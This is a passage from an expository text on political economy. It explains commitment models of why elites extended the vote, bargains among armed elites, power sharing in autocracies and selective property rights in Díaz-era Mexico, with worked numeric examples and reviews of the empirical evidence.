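Myerson offers a partial answer to the problem of renegotiation. Whenever the leader in his model has to fight a rival, the leader would choose the same 30 captains again on the same terms, so he has no reason to reopen the bargain. In peacetime he would rather keep about 23 and stop paying the rest, and only the court's power to depose him prevents that.

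### What resistance has to cost

Suppose a ruler gains *G* if he takes property without meeting joint resistance and loses *L* if he meets it. He holds back only if he thinks the chance of joint resistance is at least *G*/(*G*+*L*). With a gain of 2, as in the table, a loss of 6 deters him if he puts that chance at one in four or higher, but a loss of 1 deters him only if he puts it at two in three or higher. If he loses nothing by meeting resistance, he has no reason to hold back even when he is certain to meet it.

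A ruler who violates property rights can lose trade, taxes or his throne. People who cannot inflict any of these losses may still be safe if a stronger group defends them. In Weingast's equilibrium, however, group B defends group A partly because it may need A's help later. If A could never provide that help, the safety of its property would depend on people like the students who gave up money to protect someone else.

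## Extending the vote as a commitment to future redistribution

People who can threaten those in power this year may be unable to do so next year, because protests during a slump or after a lost war eventually end. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that this is why European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. If elites had only promised to share their wealth, they would have stopped sharing once the threat of revolution passed. With the vote, the poor could set taxes themselves even after the threat had passed.

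In the harvest game, a weak owner needs a promise from a powerful ruler. Here the owners hold the power, and the poor need a reason to believe that the owners will keep paying them.

### A promise that expires with the threat

In an example of the model, a society has 80 poor people who earn 5 a year each and 20 members of the elite who earn 105 each. Whoever holds power can tax everyone at the same rate and divide the revenue equally. Nobody sets the rate above 25 percent, because owners would then move their assets into untaxed production, which yields three quarters as much. A revolution always succeeds, but in this example it destroys about three quarters of the economy, and the poor divide what remains.

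| Yearly income | Each poor person | Each member of the elite |
|---|---|---|
| Elites share nothing | 5 | 105 |
| A 25 percent tax, shared equally | 10 | 85 |
| After a revolution | 8 | 0 |

Elites and the poor both prefer the tax to a revolution. But the poor can revolt only in some years, such as when the army is weak, and elites who keep power will pay the tax only in those years.

If the discount factor is 0.9, a revolution is worth 8/(1−0.9) = 80 to a poor person. A poor person who accepts a concession instead gets 10 this year. In each later year, the threat returns with probability *q* and brings another 10. Otherwise the poor get 5, so their average income in later years is 5 + 5*q*. The concession is therefore worth

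10 + 9(5 + 5*q*) = 55 + 45*q*,

which reaches 80 only if *q* is at least about 0.56. If the threat returns in three years out of four, the poor value the concession at about 89 and accept it. If it returns in one year out of four, they value it at about 66 and revolt. Elites can't make a better offer, because they are already paying the highest tax the economy will bear. The vote, however, brings the poor 10 every year, which is worth 100 to them.

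The vote therefore protects both the poor's claim to redistribution and the elites' claim to their remaining wealth. It turns an occasional payment to the poor into a regular one that elites cannot stop. This costs the elites less than a fifth of their income, whereas a revolution would take all of it. Their remaining wealth is safe because owners can move their assets, so voters would lose revenue by taxing above 25 percent. If owners could not do so, voters in this model would tax everything and divide it equally, and the income of each member of the elite would fall from 105 to 25.

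### Why a strong workers' movement can delay the vote

A frequent threat of revolution makes extending the vote less necessary, because the poor can expect many more concessions. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain the German case. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, and Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance but left real power with the monarchy and the Prussian landowners. Men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. Full democracy came only in 1919, after military defeat had brought the country close to revolution. Workers in Britain and France were less organized, so by this account they had more reason to distrust a temporary concession.

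Greater inequality has the opposite effect. If each member of the elite earns 130 instead of 105, while the poor still earn 5, the poor have more to gain from a revolution, and *q* has to be at least 0.71 for concessions to satisfy them. Industrialization could therefore produce democracy by enriching owners faster than workers, even if unrest became no more common.

Elites can also reduce inequality before it reaches that point. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared communism. Neither country democratized until decades later. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the reforms gave poor families enough wealth to accumulate more, so they had less to gain from a revolution. Landlords lost their land for the sake of this stability, so a dictatorship that feared the poor could seriously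 threaten one class of owners.

The threshold of 0.56 assumes that elites share nothing in quiet years. They could also make smaller payments in those years, knowing that the poor would otherwise revolt at the next opportunity. In the example, this kind of reputation prevents a revolution even if threats come only about one year in seven. If threats are rarer than that, elites gain by stopping the payments and extending the vote when the next threat comes, which the poor would accept. Reputation can therefore replace the vote in many cases, but it fails where threats are rarest, because the poor there wait longest to punish a broken promise.

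*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revised the original analysis, which predicted that elites would extend the vote as soon as a rare threat appeared. The example shows one difficulty with that result. Poor people who expect to get the vote at the next threat will accept a single concession now if *q* is above about 0.11. Elites would then prefer to make the concession and postpone the vote, but if they always postponed it, the poor would revolt. Between 0.11 and 0.56, the outcome therefore depends on what the poor expect. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, treats democratization as a matter of degree, which is closer to how Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

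### When the poor get neither money nor votes

If a revolution would leave the poor with less, elites can redistribute less and still satisfy them. The next table varies only what a poor person would earn each year after a revolution.

| Yearly income after a revolution | What prevents a revolution |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | Nothing is needed, because the poor gain nothing by revolting |
| 5.5 | A concession in threatening years, however rare they are |
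| 6 | Concessions, if *q* is at least 0.11 |
| 7 | Concessions, if *q* is at least 0.33 |
| 8 | Concessions, if *q* is at least 0.56 |
| More than 10 | Not even the vote |

In the rows for 6, 7 and 8, elites have to extend the vote once the threat is rare enough. When a revolution would yield 5 or less, the poor would still gain from a concession or the vote, but elites have no reason to offer either. A revolution can yield this little because the fighting would destroy too much or because the valuable assets, such as skills, are hard to seize.

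Elites may also be able to repress a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) adds this option and argues that elites create democracy when repression costs too much and nobody would believe their promises. Extending the vote costs each member of the elite 20 a year, worth 200 in total. If repression always works and costs *c* each time a threat appears, its total cost is *c*(1+9*q*). At *q* = 0.5, elites prefer repression if it costs less than about 36 each time. At *q* = 0.1, they would pay up to about 105, a full year's income. Rare threats make the vote more valuable to the poor, but they also make repression more attractive to elites, who pay for it less often. Anything that makes repression cheaper, including automation, also makes it more attractive to elites.

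Elites can sometimes take the vote back, although the example also assumes that they cannot. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 but removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and Louis Napoleon overthrew the republic in a coup in 1851. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2001), democracy gives elites a reason to stage a coup because it taxes them. Threats of revolution tend to come in recessions, when people have less to lose. Very unequal societies may alternate between democracy and dictatorship.

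In the example, a coup that permanently restored the old order would be worth 200 to each member of the elite. If it cost each member only 100, voters could prevent it by lowering the tax until elites lost no more than 10 a year. The poor would then earn 7.5 a year, less than the 8 they would get from a revolution, so the vote would not have satisfied them in the first place. The vote can outlast the threat that produced it, but only if taking it back remains expensive. If the poor later lose the ability to revolt, they may still be protected if soldiers refuse to support a coup or elites expect to lose from one.

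Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the poor can act together. They argue that rebels can deny the spoils to people who stay home, which removes the temptation to let others do the fighting. But they acknowledge that the coordination problem in Weingast's game would remain.

### Evidence from Europe's reforms

In the decades before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, machine-breakers attacked textile mills and cavalry charged a crowd at Peterloo in Manchester. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said he was reforming "to preserve, not to overthrow". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make other errors in presenting the evidence. The speeches would be weak evidence even if their meaning were clear, because politicians have a reason to exaggerate danger when they want reluctant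 colleagues to vote for a bill.

Domestic unrest is a poor measure of the threat too, since a government that gives way early may never face a revolt. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, instead measured the threat by revolutions in neighboring countries, reasoning that a revolution abroad shows both rulers and potential rebels what could happen at home. In two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, they found that such revolutions made suffrage reform more likely. They also found some evidence that wars triggered reform.

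Their summary for Democratic Audit, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, puts the increase in the odds of reform at 75 percent. This would raise a 4 percent chance of reform in a given year to nearly 7 percent. The relationship was stronger for countries close to the revolution in geography or language.

The advantage of studying foreign revolutions is that a country's own reform plans rarely cause a revolution in a neighboring country. But news of a revolution spreads democratic ideas as well as fear, and both spread most easily between countries that share a language. Neighbors may also suffer the same recession or war. Foreign revolutions preceded reform more often than chance would suggest, but fear is only one possible reason.

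Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, take a different approach to hidden threats. They estimate each leader's risk of revolution or coup from information such as the leader's health, then compare these risks with changes in political institutions. On their theory, leaders open up the system when the masses are the greater danger and close it when insiders are, so a ruler who fears his own officers may take rights away.

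### Riots and the election of 1831

The Swing riots let researchers study fear of revolution within one country. From August 1830, agricultural laborers in southern England attacked farms and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing their winter work. Caprettini and Voth, in *Rage Against the Machines*, found riots in 26.1 percent of the parishes with such machines and 13.6 percent of those without. The Whigs, who wanted reform, won a solid majority in the parliamentary election in the spring of 1831.

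In *Democratization Under Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the seats reformers won. Most voters were not rioters, so a vote for reform could be a response to nearby violence. Each additional riot raised the share of Whigs elected by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for past support. Across England, this amounts to about 25 of the 489 seats.

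Reform-minded districts might also have been more prone to riots. To address this, Aidt and Franck used distance from Sevenoaks, because the riots began in a nearby village and spread outward. This method gave estimates two to five times as large.

Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the larger estimates arise because the effect of riots varied between places and from one additional riot to the next. In the online appendix, he finds a clear effect in dairy areas but none in cereal areas, which fits the theory poorly because threshing machines processed grain. An additional riot raised a Whig's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points where no sitting member was running, but by only 0.3 points where one was, too little to distinguish from zero.

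Saiegh also calculates that the bill would have passed the House of Commons without the riots. The government won 42 votes on reform by an average margin of 96.5. Each seat that changes sides shifts the margin by two, so losing 26 seats would have reduced it by 52. A wider measure of exposure attributes 46 seats to the riots, but losing those would have reduced the average margin by 92, which still leaves it positive.

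This is a strong objection to the claim that local riots decided the outcome, but it does not show that fear of revolution was unimportant, because comparing constituencies cannot detect a fear that every voter in the country felt equally. The bill also had to pass the House of Lords, which rejected it in October 1831. Riots followed in Bristol and other towns, and the Lords gave way the next year after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them.

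A bigger problem for the commitment theory is who received the vote. The 1832 act enfranchised mainly middle-class men and left most rural laborers without a vote until 1884. The government responded to the Swing rioters with repression, transporting many of them to Australia and giving them no control over future taxes. The act may still have made a revolution less likely by separating the middle class from the laborers, as in Weingast's divide-and-rule game, but the model relies on a different mechanism.

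The reform of 1867 fits the theory better. It came a year after riots in London's Hyde Park, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

### How investors and taxpayers fared

Bond prices are one measure of how reform affected investors' confidence. A British government bond that paid £3 a year forever sold for about £86 when investors wanted a return of 3.5 percent, and would have sold for £75 if they had wanted 4 percent. When a reform passed, the price should have fallen if investors expected new voters to repudiate the debt, and risen if they thought the reform had prevented a revolution.

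Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt studied these bonds in *How Did Britain Democratize?* (2015), using frequent price data around the three Reform Acts and two failed campaigns by the Chartists, a mass movement for universal male suffrage. Yields rose before the reforms, as investors worried about both unrest and political deadlock, and fell afterwards. But yields also fell after the government suppressed the Chartists. Investors seem to have cared more about ending the uncertainty than about how it ended. Aidt and Franck's survey, *Democratization and the threat of revolution* (2025), reports mixed results from research on stock markets.

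If extending the vote was a commitment to redistribute, redistribution should have increased afterward. Acemoglu and Robinson report that British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent by 1927. School enrollment among ten-year-olds rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. But the government introduced health and unemployment insurance only in 1906–14, and the First World War raised taxes independently of the franchise.

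Evidence from more countries is less clear. In *Democratization and the Size of Government*, Aidt found that western European governments between 1820 and 1913 spent more per person where the franchise was wider. Revenue per person was lowest at intermediate levels of the franchise, though the franchise may not have caused this pattern, and the effects differed considerably between countries. A wider franchise can also change spending without taking much from the rich, because poorer voters may themselves pay for the services they receive.

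### Elites with other reasons to share power

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that a majority of existing voters could gain from a wider electorate. Suppose there are 20 voters and a politician has 100 to spend. He can promise about 9 to each of 11 voters, which beats a rival's offer of sewers worth 6 to everyone. But the average voter gets only 5 this way and would be better off with the sewers. With 100 voters, the politician can promise only about 2 to each member of a majority of 51, so the rival offering sewers wins.

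Lizzeri and Persico argue that elites can gain from extending the vote if new voters push politicians toward services that elites also use. They apply the argument to Britain, where growing cities badly needed clean water and drains. It can explain why reformers within the elite wanted the vote extended even without a threat of revolution. But it gives less reason to expect that poor people's claims will be protected in general, because elites gain only from the services they share.

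Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that demand for representation comes mainly from people who are growing rich but have no political power. Factory owners and merchants fear that a state run by landed elites will seize their property, so they demand a share in government. On this view, democracy begins as a defense of property against the state. Rising income inequality encourages democracy because it reflects the growth of a new propertied class, while unequal land ownership discourages it.

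This account fits the middle-class gains of 1832 better than Acemoglu and Robinson's does. It fits the later reforms less well, because people who wanted to protect their new wealth had little reason to share power with their workers. Acemoglu and Robinson found little sign that Britain's middle classes wanted the working classes to vote, and Lord Elcho, a leading opponent of reform in the 1860s, warned that it would enable the poor to tax the rich.

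Party competition is another possible motive for extending the vote. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, opposed a reform bill in 1866 and then passed a more radical one in 1867, perhaps to win the new voters' gratitude. But his act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties, where his party was strongest, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that he was limiting the damage from a change he thought inevitable. They accept that changing values explain women's suffrage in Britain better than fear does, partly because it was not expected to move much wealth from rich to poor.

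Elites can also limit in advance what a new democracy can do. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo emphasize constitutions that outgoing regimes write to protect themselves and their allies. Chile's military government adopted such a constitution in 1980. When elected government returned in 1990, it had to work with unelected senators and needed large majorities to change important laws. In the earlier example, a similar constitution might grant the vote but cap the tax at 10 percent. The elites would then lose only 8 a year and the poor would earn 7, which would satisfy the poor only if a revolution promised them no more than 7. Such a constitution can make democracy safer for existing owners, but the more it protects them, the less redistribution everyone else can expect from the vote.

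All these explanations assume that somebody in power chose to share it. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, reviewed democratizations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice might explain up to a third of them, and that in about two thirds, rulers trying to keep power made mistakes that cost them control. His online appendix cites Greece in 1974. The military government backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the regime collapsed within days. Treisman's classification requires judgments about what rulers intended, and a reform can be both a concession to a threat and a misjudgment of where it will lead. Even so, his findings seriously challenge models in which elites compare the value of every outcome and choose the best one.

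Rulers can also lose power when they lose foreign support. *Democratization during the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016) describes military and one-party governments that had used great-power rivalry to obtain support. Several gave way as the Cold War wound down. In the model's terms, the loss of foreign support raised the cost of repression, so subjects could win concessions they could not win before, even though they had become no stronger.

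## Bargains among elites who can use violence

Olson modeled the state as a single ruler, and Acemoglu and Robinson modeled the elite as a single player. For most of history, though, several powerful people in each country had their own soldiers. In *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (2006), North, Wallis and Weingast argued that such people respect one another's property because they would lose too much by fighting over it. The three expanded this argument into a 2009 book, *Violence and Social Orders*.

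They begin with two neighboring leaders who each have armed followers. Neither dares to disarm first, because the other could then kill him. But both can stay armed and leave each other's land, workers and trade alone. These assets produce more in peacetime, and the leaders collect the surplus as rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a person or asset in its present use. A war would destroy much of this rent, so each leader has a reason to keep the peace.

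North and colleagues call a society that works this way a limited access order. Its elites let only themselves and their allies enter valuable trades, hold valuable offices or form organizations. An insider's monopoly rewards him for staying peaceful, and the others leave it alone because taking it could start a war. North and colleagues think this has been the normal form of society for 10,000 years and still is in most countries. In about two dozen "open access" countries, almost anyone can start a company or a political party, and competition maintains order instead.

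### What each side could win by fighting

Suppose two factions share rents worth 100 in total over the coming years. A war would destroy 30, and the winner would take the remaining 70. At even odds, each faction expects 35 from fighting, so it accepts any larger share. An equal split gives each faction 50, so neither fights.

If one faction then acquires better weapons and the odds move to 80:20 in its favor, it expects 56 from a war, which is more than it gets from the equal split.

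| Odds of winning | Stronger faction expects from war | Weaker faction expects from war | Stronger faction's share in a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 35 | 35 | 35 to 65 |
| 80:20 | 56 | 14 | 56 to 86 |
| 100:0 | 70 | 0 | 70 to 100 |

Privileges therefore have to change when the balance of power shifts. The weaker faction's property was safe when the factions were evenly matched, but now that faction must give some of it up or fight, even if it has broken no agreement. North and colleagues conclude that rights in a limited access order are always personal and open to revision, regardless of the law.

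Since war destroys 30, some split always exists that both factions prefer to fighting, but they may fail to agree on it. If each believes it has more than a 71 percent chance of winning, each demands more than half, and no split satisfies both. The weaker faction may also refuse a fair adjustment because, if it gives up 10 today, its rival can use that wealth to hire more soldiers and demand another 10 next year.

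The bargain also gives elites a reason to keep other people out of trade. If the factions opened trade to everyone, competition might reduce their rents from 100 to 60, leaving 30 for each. A faction that won a war could close the market again and collect 70, so at even odds fighting would be worth 35, more than the 30 it would get from peace. Opening the market might therefore start a civil war, even though it would make the country richer.

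People outside the elite get little from this arrangement. North and colleagues argue that the coalition can survive without their support, so these outsiders cannot punish it for breaking a promise. They respond by investing less, hiding what they have and looking for a patron. Even a rich merchant or bishop needs an armed ally in case war breaks out.

North and colleagues concede in a footnote that a leader certain never to face another rival would do better to destroy the current one and keep everything. They think the bargain lasts because new rivals always appear.

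### From privileges to general rights

North and colleagues list three "doorstep conditions" that let elites deal with one another on the basis of impersonal rights, which belong to anyone who meets a general description.

The first is law for elites. Courts must apply the same rules to everyone of a given rank, though the rules may favor some ranks over others. The second is organizations that outlive their members. A partnership ends when a partner dies, but a corporation continues and still owes its debts. The state must also last in this sense, as England's did once Parliament guaranteed the crown's loans. Rome's institutions survived for centuries, but each emperor could cancel his predecessor's agreements, and some killed the heir their predecessor had named.

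Political control of force is the third condition and the hardest to meet. A faction that gives up its soldiers has to believe that whoever commands the army will not rob it. This requires agreement about when the army may use force, and civilian organizations strong enough to punish violations, for instance by cutting off the army's money. Such organizations depend on the first two conditions. Once all three hold, a merchant can sign a contract with a stranger from another faction without worrying about which side each would take in a civil war.

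Rights then spread to others if elites gain from including them. In the 1810s Massachusetts began to tax bank capital to limit the number of banks. The tax brought in more than the state earned from its own bank shares, so the state sold its shares and let new banks open. By the early 1830s the tax supplied over half of the state's revenue. North and colleagues describe a similar change in corporations, which began as privileges for insiders. One of the first was the Russia Company, through which powerful English aristocrats held a monopoly on trade with Russia. By the early nineteenth century the legal form was familiar, and Britain, France and the United States could open it to others simply by granting more charters.

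Competition with other countries can have the same effect. A state that needs a mass army may have to give its soldiers political rights, as some Greek cities did. In each case, elites widen access to get money or military strength, and they may not foresee how far the change will go.

### Dictators and their allies

A modern dictator also shares power with people who could remove him. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) describes a dictator who uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik finds that insiders carried out about two thirds of the unconstitutional removals of dictators between 1946 and 2008.

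The faction example shows why the allies' timing matters. At even odds, an ally expects 35 from a fight. If the ally does nothing while the dictator replaces officers and builds up a private guard, the odds may reach 80:20 in the dictator's favor, and the dictator can then cut the ally's share from 50 to just over 14. The ally should therefore act early, but a coup over a harmless appointment would waste 30. Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, where allies can still threaten the ruler, from established ones, where the ruler has become too powerful for them to do so.

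Councils and parties can help by showing allies what the dictator is doing, but Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, find that such institutions work only if the allies could credibly rebel. In their model, the threat of rebellion depends on the allies' political opportunities, not on a focal point that coordinates their beliefs. This challenges Weingast's emphasis on public rules, at least for small groups of insiders. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) similarly argue that a ruler who hands out money has not shared power unless he also gives the recipients some way to punish him for breaking a promise.

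Former rebels often have those means. Meng and Paine observe in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion typically last a long time. A rebel leader has to delegate control to his commanders to win battles, and their shared history makes his later promises to them more credible. The commanders' property may be very safe as a result, but this does not protect a farmer who was never a commander.

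### Ruling parties and private investment

To attract investment, an autocrat can create a group able to resist him. In *Investment Without Democracy*, Gehlbach and Keefer (2007) argue that a well-organized ruling party enables its members to resist by letting them learn how he treats other members.

An example with 100 investors, each holding one unit, illustrates their model. Resistance is safe only if more than 20 investors join, and a ruler who provokes it keeps only 40 percent of what he tries to take. If his party has 50 members, he can rob 20 of them without provoking resistance and keep 20 units. Robbing all 50 would also leave him with 20, so he has no reason to rob the rest. With 60 members, he would rob them all because he would keep 24. A party of 20 would be too small to resist safely. To restrain the ruler, the party must be large enough to resist but small enough that he gains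 nothing by robbing all of it.

Even in the best case, each member has a 40 percent chance of being robbed. Outsiders cannot see what happens to one another, so the ruler robs all of them. They expect this and invest nothing.

Gehlbach and Keefer apply the model to China. Mao purged officials who might have organized against him. After his death, Deng Xiaoping introduced regular rules for promotion, with colleagues taking part in evaluations, and confidential news reports reached more officials. Local officials then reinvested the profits of businesses owned by towns and villages, though no court guaranteed that they would keep the returns. Incomes grew by less than 2.5 percent a year between 1952 and 1980, and growth tripled afterwards. The government also legalized much private production in these years, which would have raised growth under almost any theory.

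The cross-country evidence comes from autocracies between 1975 and 2004, with the ruling party's age as a measure of how well organized it is. Where the party was ten years older, private investment tended to be higher by one percentage point of GDP (the median was about 12.5 percent). The estimate for foreign investment was less than a third as large and not statistically significant, which fits the theory if most foreign investors are outsiders.

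A ruling party's age at the start of an autocratic period predicted investment slightly better than its age at the end. Gehlbach and Keefer would expect the opposite if investment were keeping the party in power. Their 2012 article, *Private Investment and the Institutionalization of Collective Action in Autocracies*, used three measures of members' ability to act together and again found higher investment where that ability was greater, along with some evidence of a lower risk of expropriation.

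One of those measures was the competitiveness of legislative elections, but other research is less favorable to legislatures. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (2014) describes a study in which Nathan Jensen, Edmund Malesky and Stephen Weymouth used an investor survey and political risk ratings. They found that autocratic legislatures did not protect investors from the government but did help protect them from each other. A legislature can therefore improve company law without limiting the ruler.

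### Power without soldiers

Mushtaq Khan, an economist at SOAS University of London, defines power more broadly, as "holding power", or how long a group can hold out in a conflict. This depends on the losses the group can absorb as well as those it can inflict, and money, followers and legitimacy all contribute to it. When a distribution of power and a set of institutions sustain each other, Khan calls the combination a political settlement.

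In the table, a faction with no chance of winning expects to gain nothing from a war. But if it can organize strikes that destroy 30 before it loses, its rival still gains by paying it something not to strike. Khan's approach therefore explains why unarmed groups that can cause trouble sometimes get a share.

Khan also showed that secure privileges can be bad for growth. In the 1960s both South Korea and Pakistan subsidized chosen industrial firms. South Korean firms had few powerful protectors, so the government could withdraw support from those that performed badly. In Pakistan, firms could share their subsidies with political factions that defended them. By Khan's account, this made the Pakistani owners' privileges more secure, but they built worse factories than the Korean owners did.

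### Three countries

*Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, a World Bank paper by North, Wallis and colleagues, applied the theory to poorer countries, and a 2013 book, *In the Shadow of Violence*, examined nine of them. The histories of three of these countries show what the theory can and cannot explain.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo fits the rule that privileges must follow power. A peace agreement made the leaders of its two main rebel movements vice presidents in 2003. One of them, Jean-Pierre Bemba, lost the presidential election of 2006 and his office, but he kept an armed guard, so he had lost privileges without losing the power to fight. In March 2007 his men fought the army in the capital. Hundreds of people died, and Bemba left the country.

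In Bangladesh, two parties alternated in power and each used office to reward its supporters. North and colleagues quoted a report from October 2006 that politicians were buying bullet-proof vests before an election and that the army might step in, which it did in January 2007. Yet the economy kept growing by about 6 percent a year, helped by clothing exports. The factions may have left exporters alone because whoever won would want their earnings, but that explanation is closer to Olson's theory than to the idea of a bargain among armed elites.

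South Korea fits the doorstep conditions less easily. After a coup in 1961, the new military government arrested leading businessmen and released them once they had agreed to invest in industry. Owners without soldiers were at its mercy, but the economy grew extremely fast. Competitive presidential elections returned in 1987, but a civilian president did not remove the faction of officers that had dominated the army until 1993. Political control of the military seems to have come at least partly after the opening of politics, although the theory suggests it should have come first.

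### Can anyone measure it?

The theory risks becoming circular. If a faction has large privileges, an observer can always say it must have been powerful, and if it loses them, the observer can say its power must have declined. Bemba's defeat could mean that his privileges had fallen below his power, or that the government had correctly judged him to be weak.

One answer is to measure power separately. *How Is Power Shared in Africa?* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2015) compared cabinet posts with the size of ethnic groups in 15 countries and found that groups received posts roughly in proportion to their numbers. Population is only a rough measure of the ability to fight, but a ruler cannot change it by handing out jobs. Formal models also help by giving researchers something more definite to test. *The economics of the limited access order* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2015), for example,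 works out when an elite large enough to contain bandits will emerge.

Classifying whole countries is more difficult. In *England*, Hough and Grier point out that the 2009 book dates England's move to a "mature" limited access order to the 1600s, while the 2013 book dates Mexico's to the 1990s. They doubt that England in the 1600s was anywhere near as advanced as Mexico in the 1980s.

Measures of how much power a dictator holds personally also correlate only weakly with one another. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares six of them and finds correlations of 0.12 to 0.46. On one measure, economies grew by an average of 2.31 percent a year under autocracies with working institutions and 1.37 percent where power was concentrated in one person or a small group. Private investment was also lower in the second group. But several of the other measures showed no clear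 difference in growth, so the paper offers moderate support for the idea that organized insiders protect investment.

### How the bargain widens

The most serious gap in the theory is its account of how societies move from limited to open access. North and colleagues admit that they know even less about this move than about how either kind of society works. By their count, only eight countries have made it since the Second World War. The three doorstep conditions describe countries that were ready to change, but they do not predict which countries will change or when. Elites who have met all three can still keep everyone else out.

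North and colleagues offer only a partial answer. They require any explanation of the change to show that each step suited the people in power when they took it. This makes a gradual opening easier to believe, but it also means that outsiders can expect to be included only when that suits those in power. Massachusetts admitted new bankers because they paid more in tax than the state had earned from the old privileges, and it would have had no such reason to admit people who brought in no revenue.

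## Secure property for a favored few under autocracy

A ruler can attract investment by protecting only some people's property. A manufacturer will build a factory if he expects to keep it, even if the government robs his neighbors. Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer based a theory on this point in *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), a study of Mexico from 1876 to 1929. They argue that Mexico's rulers offered selective property rights, meaning that ownership was secure only for chosen asset holders. Much of Mexico's industry grew even though its congress and courts were too weak to restrain a president and the country often had no stable government after 1910.

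### Paying someone to punish the government

In this theory, a government gives some owners a privilege that earns rents, such as a monopoly or a tariff on foreign competitors. The owners share the rents with a third party whose support the government needs, perhaps regional strongmen or a union. If the government robs the owners, the third party loses income too and has a reason to punish the government. Members of a limited access order defend their privileges with their own soldiers, but these owners may have no soldiers and instead pay people who do to protect them.

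Haber and his coauthors call the arrangement vertical political integration, because it blurs the line between owners and government. Wasserman (2005) explains in *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* that it needs only a credible threat of retaliation, not the rule of law or a stable regime. A foreign power that might intervene can also supply the threat.

An invented example shows how much the third party has to receive. Suppose a ruler could seize a bank's reserves of 100. The bank lends to him cheaply, which is worth 10 a year to him, and a seizure would end this from next year. His discount factor is 0.8, as in the example of the medieval merchants, so losing 10 a year is equivalent to losing 40 today, and the seizure would leave him 60 ahead. Now suppose the bank also pays state governors a yearly share of its profits. The governors could remove the ruler and restore the bank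 by revolting, which would cost them 10.

| Governors' yearly share | Their gain from revolting after a seizure | Ruler's gain if he pays them not to revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 60 (no payment needed) |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 70 | −10 |

Governors who receive 10 a year from the bank would revolt if the ruler robbed it and kept everything. But he can prevent this by giving them 30 of what he takes, and still gain 30 himself. Once the bank pays them more than 17.5 a year, he can no longer afford to buy them off. A bank in a competitive market would struggle to pay that much, so it needs a monopoly to earn the extra profit that pays for its protection.

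### Díaz and the bankers

Porfirio Díaz, who dominated Mexico from 1876 to 1911, needed money to defeat his rivals or buy their support. His government could not collect much tax, and Mexico's past defaults had made European lenders unwilling to help. After a financial crisis in the 1880s, the government turned to a new private bank, Banamex. It gave the bank near-total control of federal finances and a monopoly on issuing banknotes, and received a large line of credit in return.

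The monopoly did not last, because a rival bank also had powerful friends and obtained similar privileges. When a law of 1884 banned banks without a federal charter from issuing notes, several state governors resisted. The most important was Luis Terrazas of Chihuahua, who had banking interests himself. A compromise that became law in 1897 let each governor award one bank charter in his state, and the governors gave these charters to their allies. According to Wasserman, Maurer concludes from research on these banks that this arrangement tied the governors' interests to the bankers' and so made the bankers' property safer.

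The banks lent mostly to their own directors' businesses, and shareholders knew about it. Nobody enforced disclosure laws, so outsiders had no reliable way to judge other borrowers. Only two banks failed with losses to depositors while Díaz was in power.

### What survived the revolution

A revolution drove Díaz from office in 1911, and the worst of the civil war that followed lasted from 1914 to 1917. If investment depended on a stable government, it should have collapsed for much longer than those worst years.

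Mexico's oil production rose every year from 1910 to 1921, by which time the country produced a quarter of the world's output. Haber, Razo and Maurer's chapter *Petroleum* points out that oil companies were tempting targets because they had sunk a great deal of money into wells and anyone could measure what they shipped. The same economists' *When the Law Does Not Matter* (2003) attributes the companies' safety partly to the industry's technology, which limited what a government could take, and partly to foreign governments willing to defend them.

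Mexico's mining output fell between 1913 and 1917, mainly because armies cut the railways. It then recovered, and by the end of the 1920s the country was producing more copper, silver and lead than in any year before the revolution. One reason, according to the book's chapter *Mining*, is that neither the warring factions nor the governments of the 1920s knew how to run the mines and smelters themselves.

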